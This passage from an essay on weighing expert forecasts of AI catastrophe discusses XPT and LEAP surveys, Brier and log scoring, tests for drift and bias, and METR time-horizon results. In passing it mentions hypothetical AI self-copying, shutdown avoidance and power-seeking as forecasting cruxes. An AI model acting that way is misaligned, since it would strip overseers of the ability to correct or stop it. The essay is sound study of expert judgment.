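The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would still leave about 95% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue human values, while the sceptics' were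 about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The speed of AI's economic effects, a common subject of public argument, was a weak crux for both groups.

Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but not clearly in response to the other group's arguments. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

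One finding does point towards group loyalty. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that participants trust their peers' reasoning and expect them to change their minds only in response to important new information. But participants who defer to their friends would give the same answer, and the project could not distinguish between the two explanations.

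The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most experts would respond to such a debate. One participant made a similar point in the comments under the institute's summary, arguing that we learn less about the arguments when they fail to convince superforecasters picked for their scepticism than when they fail to convince ones picked at random. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters in the earlier XPT were close to a random draw and had not been persuaded either.

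When the evidence is very noisy, people with different priors can discuss it honestly for weeks and stay far apart, so the lack of convergence doesn't prove that either side was irrational. A reader can look for more specific signs that an expert's answer comes from commitment to a side.

### Four tests for a reader

The first test is to separate factual claims from values. An expert who calls AI risk "unacceptable" has combined a probability with a judgment about how much danger people should tolerate. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Field's respondents also separated the two. Of those who rated the statements, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

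Asking experts for a number doesn't remove the influence of their values. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, measured economists' politics from the wording of their articles. Columbia Business School gives an example from this research, using estimates of how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. The most left-wing economist's estimate implies a best top tax rate of 77%, while the most right-wing economist's implies 60%.

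A reader can also look for correlations between opinions that have no logical connection. Someone who thinks AI will never have its own goals has a good reason to worry less about losing control of it, so a correlation between those beliefs is little evidence of bias. A correlation between experts' views on copyright and their estimates of the chance that AI will resist shutdown would be more suspicious.

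The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues shows why this test needs care. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), which makes sense given that belief. They were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%), which could reflect a shared outlook or the way the question was asked. Respondents gave only one main worry, and 2% of those who accepted inevitability named hype, compared with 10% of those who rejected it, so more of the first group were left to name something else. Those who accepted inevitability were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so they can't simply be classed as a group that fears AI.

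The third test is to ask what evidence would change the expert's mind, and by how much. Let c be the chance that some event happens, P₁ the expert's estimate of catastrophe if it does, and P₀ the estimate if it doesn't. For a consistent expert, the present estimate is

P = cP₁ + (1 − c)P₀.

An expert's current risk estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which averages to 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). By the same rule, an expert who would become more worried if an AI system failed a safety test must become at least slightly less worried if it passes,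 and a sceptic who treats every safe year as reassuring must become more worried after a serious accident. An expert who can think of no result that would change their estimate may be right, but future evidence will not help anyone find out.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. Suppose a company's employee would publicly call its models dangerous 30% of the time if they were dangerous and 2% of the time if they weren't, and would otherwise call them safe. A listener should multiply the odds of danger by 15 if the employee calls the models dangerous, but only by about 0.7 (70% divided by 98%) if the employee calls them safe.

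An expert's interests include standing among friends and colleagues as well as money. Evan Hubinger's high estimate of extinction risk went against Anthropic's commercial interest, but many people in AI safety would agree with it. His view that current models are low-risk suits Anthropic but goes against what an alarmist would want to say. The superforecasters' early date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench is a clearer example of a judgment that goes against the forecaster's own interest.

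### Criticism of the safety community and of its critics

People who work on AI safety share much of their reading and funding, and critics think they share blind spots too. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of more immediate harms that fall unequally on different groups. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary sees safety workers' sense of purpose as another source of bias. If AI threatens humanity, the people trying to prevent the disaster are among the most important in history, and they would lose that purpose if the risk turned out to be tiny.

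The concerned participants also rely on long chains of reasoning, and a commenter asks whether they trust such arguments on other subjects. If so, they have a general method, which may be good or bad, but if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The institute lists this as a question for future research. In the group's defence, someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which usually takes more steps than pointing out that the event has never happened.

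The critics have commitments too. A superforecaster who has succeeded by assuming that the world changes slowly has a reason to keep assuming it. Scholars who study present harms compete with the safety community for money and attention. Motives are easy to invent for either side, so a motive alone should count for little.

O'Donovan and colleagues' report shows that a critic's conclusions can also go beyond the data. They write that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people furthest from a technology are the most impressed by it. But 36% of the British public they surveyed saw no way for AI to have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. On a question about training data, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. So the researchers, who are closer to AI, were more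 enthusiastic about it and more certain in their answer about training data. The team may have been thinking of prominent executives and commentators rather than the public, but they did not measure how uncertain those people are. They also advise policymakers to work on present risks rather than speculate about future ones. That advice depends on how much weight future catastrophes deserve, which can't be determined by counting researchers' main worries.

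## Score the forecasts that can be scored

Once an outcome is known, anyone can compare it with the forecasts, regardless of who funded them or what the forecasters wanted to be true. Many people who estimate the danger of AI have also made shorter-term forecasts, and some of those can now be scored.

### How scoring works

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

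Brier score = (p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

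A lower log score is again better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69. The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million get Brier scores of 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but log scores of 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who gave the disaster zero probability gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast later.

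Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to avoid seeming alarmist, it worsens to 0.25.

A scorer draws a calibration curve by grouping many forecasts by stated probability and plotting how often the events in each group happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. But calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier and log scores measure both calibration and how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

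The low end of the calibration curve takes the most data to check. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a long series a 3% chance and another gives 0.38%. These are the two XPT medians for extinction from AI. On average, it would take about 80 independent events for the record to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 if 3% is right, and about 160 for it to favour the second by as much if 0.38% is right.

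### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

In 2022 the XPT's participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

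The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Their log scores are 3.77 and 2.45. Both groups did much worse than someone who said 50% would have. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.7, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. A reader who had favoured the superforecasters by 4 to 1 because of their past record should now trust the two groups about equally.

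One result can't show much more than that. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in every 43 tries, and the XPT asked 172 questions. People also remember this question because the answer was a surprise, which makes it a poor sample of anyone's forecasting.

The institute gives the same comparison for three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

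| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be right only if the questions were independent. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have done so on every question. Together, the four results are stronger evidence than a single result but far weaker than four independent ones.

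### Tetlock's political experts

The classic study of expert forecasting is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between the mid-1980s and 2003 he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, they estimated how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease.

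On average, the experts did worse than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance. They also did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current conditions or the recent trend would continue. Formal statistical models did better still.

Tetlock then looked for traits that separated better forecasters from worse ones. Experts on the left and right were about equally accurate, and so were optimists and pessimists. Doctorates and long experience made little difference either. How they reasoned mattered more. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

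This is compatible with the partisan gap that Kay and colleagues found in forecasts of economic growth. Two camps can be wrong about different things and still have similar overall scores, so an expert's ideology may indicate which way a particular forecast leans without indicating who forecasts better overall. The distinction between hedgehogs and foxes also favours neither side of the AI debate. Someone who predicts catastrophe from a single argument about machine goals is reasoning like a hedgehog, and so is someone who dismisses it with the single rule that the world changes slowly.

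Tetlock's later work produced the superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues report that most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel, which Tetlock helps to run, finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. They also cite evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for several years, which is hard to explain by luck.

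### The first results from the XPT

The XPT is the best available test of whether such skill carries over to AI, because the same people forecast both near-term events and human extinction. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

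The experts who finished the XPT may not represent those who signed up. A commenter on the institute's announcement of the tournament pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, so the people who finished were probably unusually keen.

Both groups underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

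On all of these questions the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may show that they understood AI, or only that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, a bias that happened to help with AI in those years. Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

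As in Tetlock's study, simple rules were hard to beat. The typical participant did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to the opinion of its most quoted member. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

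The success of simple forecasting rules doesn't favour either side on AI, because a no-change rule supports the sceptics, while extending the trend in AI abilities supports people who expect rapid progress. Neither rule gives a probability that such progress ends in disaster.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for a reader comparing 3% with 0.38%. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several dangers by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

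Superforecasters' records therefore do not show that their low estimate of extinction risk is the better one. The experts were less surprised by AI's progress, but that does not validate their higher estimate either.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual level. A score based on 38 questions is also partly luck, which hides some of any real relationship. If 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as

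0.25 × √0.30 ≈ 0.14,

which is just too small to detect. The XPT can rule out a strong link but not a modest one.

Another commenter under the announcement countered that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus had both done very well in recent public contests, and that they gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that people in these circles influence one another.

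More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't, so years without such an event would do little to show which group forecast better.

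### LEAP's forecasts and the events of 2026

Few of LEAP's questions have resolved so far, but two of its forecasts about AI abilities already look too low.

One such forecast concerns the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that an AI model can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

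Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise experts expected over eight months had happened before the survey closed.

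*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newer results. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are for 50% success, so they aren't directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts, which are for 80%. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, above all three medians with more than a month of the year left. At the same pace it would reach 8 hours in early 2027, whereas the median expert had forecast 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

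The measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one human tester and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3 hours 6 minutes estimate could be from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A scorer can still mark forecasts of the number METR publishes, but a small miss is weak evidence of who understood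 the technology better.

Forecasts can also be scored too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The harder tasks make the comparison inexact, but on present evidence her January forecast was a good one.

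The other forecast was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by various dates. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Victoria Bazir reports a figure of 20% by 2030.

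On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

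The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 on this outcome, and the 20% forecast gets 0.64. Neither number fully reflects how surprising the timing was. If the 20% were spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, the chance of success by November 2026 would have been about 5%, and experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance.

Whether an event resolves a forecast depends on how the forecast question is worded. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That clearly meets LEAP's standard of substantial assistance. It would not satisfy Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work alone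 and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof therefore does not show that the seventeen forecasters there were wrong to give a median date of December 2035.

These early results exaggerate how badly the panel did. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve as "no" until 2030. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 such events, and five have happened so far. Those five are the only resolved questions, and their average Brier score is 0.64. When all 100 have resolved, the average should be 0.16.

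AI has improved fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The record therefore shows that most forecasters underestimated AI on checkable problems. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts of abilities that require judgment, and very weak evidence about whether capable systems will cause a catastrophe.

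### Scoring by agreement with other forecasters

When a question can't be resolved in time, organisers sometimes use intersubjective scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. LEAP does something similar for artificial general intelligence, resolving its question by the panel's own later judgment. The question whose results the institute first misreported is resolved the same way.

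The attraction is speed, since organisers can score a forecast about 2100 this month. Predicting other people's answers can also take real understanding, because a forecaster has to know which arguments they find convincing. But this kind of scoring can reward conformity. If a forecaster states f and the group's median turns out to be m, a squared-error score is

(f − m)².

Her best answer is whatever she expects the median, m, to be. Suppose she has seen a worrying safety test result that nobody else knows about and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, but expects the median to be 5%. To get the best score she should answer 5%, so what she learned from the test never reaches the reader. If everyone does the same, the group can settle on any number, because each member gets a perfect score by repeating it.

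The XPT's organisers reduced this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others' forecasts. They paid bonuses to people who both predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations, so a participant could earn the bonus without hiding her own view.

Readers can still reward conformity if they treat skill at predicting other people's forecasts as a sign of good judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants with this skill gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could happen without any insight into the danger, so it doesn't by itself support the sceptics. Suppose 70 participants put a risk at 1% and 30 put it at 20%, and everyone assumes that others think as they do. The 70 predict the group's median of 1% perfectly, while the other 30 miss it by 19 percentage points.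 The best predictors of opinion give low estimates because they belong to the majority.

The institute is testing whether persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of others' views are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting. It plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Intersubjective scores, which measure how well people predict their colleagues' views, will deserve some weight if the participants who did best on them in 2022 also turn out to have forecast events most accurately.

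## Test a series of forecasts for drift

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but some groups have now answered the same question more than once. A reader can check whether new evidence explains the changes in their answers. If it doesn't, the answers have drifted, and influence is one possible cause.

### Remove the effect of changing membership

A group's average forecast can change just because its membership does. Suppose some members of a panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the rest put it at 2%. If the worried members make up 30% of the panel, the mean is 7.4%. If their share grows to 50%, the mean rises to 11%, even if nobody changes their mind. The median can jump further, from 2% when the worried members are a minority to 20% when they are a majority.

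Composition change often happens alongside conversion, in which members change their minds. Suppose the worried members also raise their estimate from 20% to 24% while their share grows. The mean then rises by 5.6 points, from 7.4% to 13%. Conversion alone would have added 1.2 points with the old membership and 2 points with the new one, so it explains between about a fifth and just over a third of the rise.

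The simplest fix is to compare only the people who answered both times. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, a question it had also asked nine months earlier. Panellists gave a probability for each level of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

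New members cannot have caused these shifts. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the gap between them roughly halved. The groups have different employers and colleagues, so news about AI is a more likely cause than pressure on either group. But the scale measures how much AI changes society, for better or worse, so a higher score doesn't mean more worry.

The averages also hide a lot of individual movement. Over nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level (the distance between credit cards and electricity) and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of this is probably noise from people who read the scale differently the second time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys of the same people may help to separate such noise from real changes of mind. However, matching leaves out everyone who quit the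 panel, and they may have changed their minds in a different way.

ESPAI's best-known shift is harder to interpret because the surveys had different samples. The forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The extra publication venues in the 2023 survey probably did not cause the 13-year shift, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to everyone else's.

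That check can't show whether newcomers to the field, or a different mix of people willing to answer, moved the date. The shift is large enough that researchers changing their minds probably explains most of it. Even the half of the 2023 sample who saw the version of the question that produces later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the whole 2022 sample. But without matched respondents, nobody can say how many researchers changed their minds or by how much.

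The small 2022 sample also limits how well ESPAI can measure changes in worry. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 15.7% among 149 people in 2022 and 16.2% among 1,321 people in 2023. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a three-point fall to a four-point rise in the average.

### Why a rational forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction

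Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, explain the basic rule with forecasts of rain. Suppose that every Monday someone gives an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday she lowers it to 20%. Her Monday and Tuesday forecasts can't both be well calibrated, because the first would require rain on 80% of Fridays and the second on 20%.

She could instead say 50% on Monday and then watch a weather report that moves her to 60% half the time and 40% the other half. Both days' forecasts can then be calibrated, because they obey the averaging rule from the test of what would change an expert's mind:

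p(today) = expected value of p(tomorrow).

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If she expects the next piece of evidence to raise her estimate on average, she has a reason to raise it now. Similarly, if outsiders can reliably predict that an organisation's next annual risk estimate will be higher on average, the organisation is not making full use of what it knows in its current estimate.

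### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that doesn't require anyone to know the outcome or judge the evidence. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast:

movement = (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + …

One measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if, on average, they end up more certain.

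For example, a forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. The other half of the time, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is therefore 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

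Now suppose a panel's estimates of an AI catastrophe over five years are 10, 20, 15, 30 and 25%.

- Movement is 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.0375.
- Uncertainty goes from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the reduction is −0.0975.
- Excess movement is 0.0375 − (−0.0975) = 0.135.

The panel changed its mind repeatedly and ended up less certain than it began. That looks bad, but most of the excess has little to do with the zigzag. For a single step from p to p′, the excess simplifies to

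(2p − 1)(p − p′).

When p is below 50%, the first bracket is negative, so every rise adds to the excess and every fall reduces it. A panel that went straight from 10% to 25% would have an excess of 0.12, and one that went straight from 10% to 1% would have an excess of about −0.07. On a question where most estimates are low, a group that becomes more worried will therefore tend to look as if it moved too much, and a group that becomes less worried will tend to look as if it moved too little, regardless of which group is right.

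One series proves nothing because the two quantities are equal only on average, over all the ways the evidence might have turned out. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to a 40% chance of reaching 25% at some point, so seeing this happen once is no reason for suspicion. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a forecast that starts at 10% and eventually resolves, movement above about 1.64 would be rare enough to count as evidence by itself. The panel's movement was 0.0375, less than a fortieth of that.

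With many series, a smaller excess becomes informative. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 80 series like the panel's. The series need to come from many different questions, because experts answering the same question all react to the same news.

Augenblick and Rabin had that much data from a study in which 3,408 volunteers predicted 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Excess movement seemed to be a personal trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have more in the second half too (a correlation of 0.71). Careless typing is an unlikely explanation, since answers near 50% would typically have to be off by about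 13 points.

Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is free of influence. A forecaster can pass while ignoring a piece of evidence or never changing their answer. An organisation that repeated a figure of 5% for ten years to please its funder would pass, because its movement and uncertainty reduction would both be zero.

The test is also poor at detecting a steady bias in one direction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who started at 60% when the correct figure was 50%, then updated correctly on all later evidence. With 100 series, their test detected the error only 6% of the time, about as often as it raises a false alarm. A simpler test, which checks whether the average revision is zero, detected the error 52% of the time. The simpler test is therefore a better starting point for a reader looking for political or financial influence, with revisions towards greater danger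 counted as positive and those towards safety as negative.

The movement test can't be applied to the published figures for either the 13-year shift in ESPAI or the change in LEAP's average scores. The test works on probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. An average date has no such bounds, so an analyst can't judge whether it moved too much without knowing how uncertain the forecasters were. LEAP's organisers do have the data to run the test, because panellists gave a probability for every level of the scale. But with only two rounds, each person supplies a single revision, and most of those revisions respond to the same nine months of news.

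The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) could eventually provide a longer series. Since September 2026 it has published weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks by a group of leading AI models. But forecasts that start at low probabilities have little expected movement to test. The institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports that LEAP experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. A forecast that starts there has an expected total movement of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 before it resolves, so an analyst would need about 153 such questions, all independent and resolved, to reach a total of 3. The group's composition may also change. If the institute replaces one AI model with another, the average may jump even though no model has revised its forecast.

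### Revisions that predict what comes next

Economists have older tests for a related fault, taking in news too slowly. In 1987 William Nordhaus proposed checking whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next:

this revision = a + b × previous revision.

For a forecaster who uses news fully and at once, b is zero. If b is 0.4, a rise of 5 points this year implies a further rise of 2 points next year, which the forecaster should have included already. In the forecasts Nordhaus examined, revisions tended to continue in the same direction, so b was positive. The example panel's revisions of +10, −5, +15 and −5 points alternate instead, as they would if its members overreacted to news and then partly corrected themselves, though four revisions are far too few to tell. The result can also depend on how often the organisers survey the panel, since a yearly survey would miss an overreaction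 that forecasters correct within a month.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compared revisions with outcomes in a 2015 study. Their regression is

outcome − forecast = a + b × latest revision.

For the average forecast of US inflation by professional forecasters, b was about 1.2. When that average rose by one point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by about 1.2 points. The average forecast had therefore moved only about 45% as far as the news warranted (1 ÷ 2.2).

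This is consistent with the finding that volunteers changed their minds too much, because Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied a group average, which can adjust slowly even if every member is rational. Each forecaster sees different pieces of news, and the average moves only part of the way until the others have seen that news too.

Forecasts for advanced AI have steadily shifted towards earlier dates. Influence could explain this, but an important alternative is that honest forecasters keep underestimating the technology and so keep revising in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a little.

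Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression can distinguish slow updating from constant pressure. A slow forecaster lags behind the news whether it points to faster or slower progress, which gives a positive b. A forecaster under constant pressure to sound alarming, or reassuring, errs in the same direction whatever the news, which gives a nonzero constant a. A bad model of the technology could produce the same constant, so the regression can show a lean but not its cause. It also needs known outcomes, so it can't test forecasts of extinction.

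### Carlsmith and Lewis on predictable worry

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale rule to fear of AI. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even if they had expected better models. In one of his examples, a person gives an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, she will put it at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be

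0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If a forecaster puts the risk at 18% because she isn't frightened by a model that doesn't exist yet, she can already predict that she will become more worried on average, so she should raise her estimate now.

The rule also limits how confident a sceptic can be. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever grow x times larger. An expert who says 2% should therefore give herself at most a 20% chance of ever saying 10%. Carlsmith used his own record as a warning. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed, much lower than the risk he expected to feel when facing them. He soon more than doubled his estimate, and he suspected that he had made a mistake rather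 than received surprising evidence.

The martingale rule requires only that the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts equal today's forecast. A forecaster may be almost certain of a small move in one direction, as long as a small chance of a large move in the other direction balances it. Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting, therefore objected to the cruder idea that a sound forecast should move up and down without any trend.

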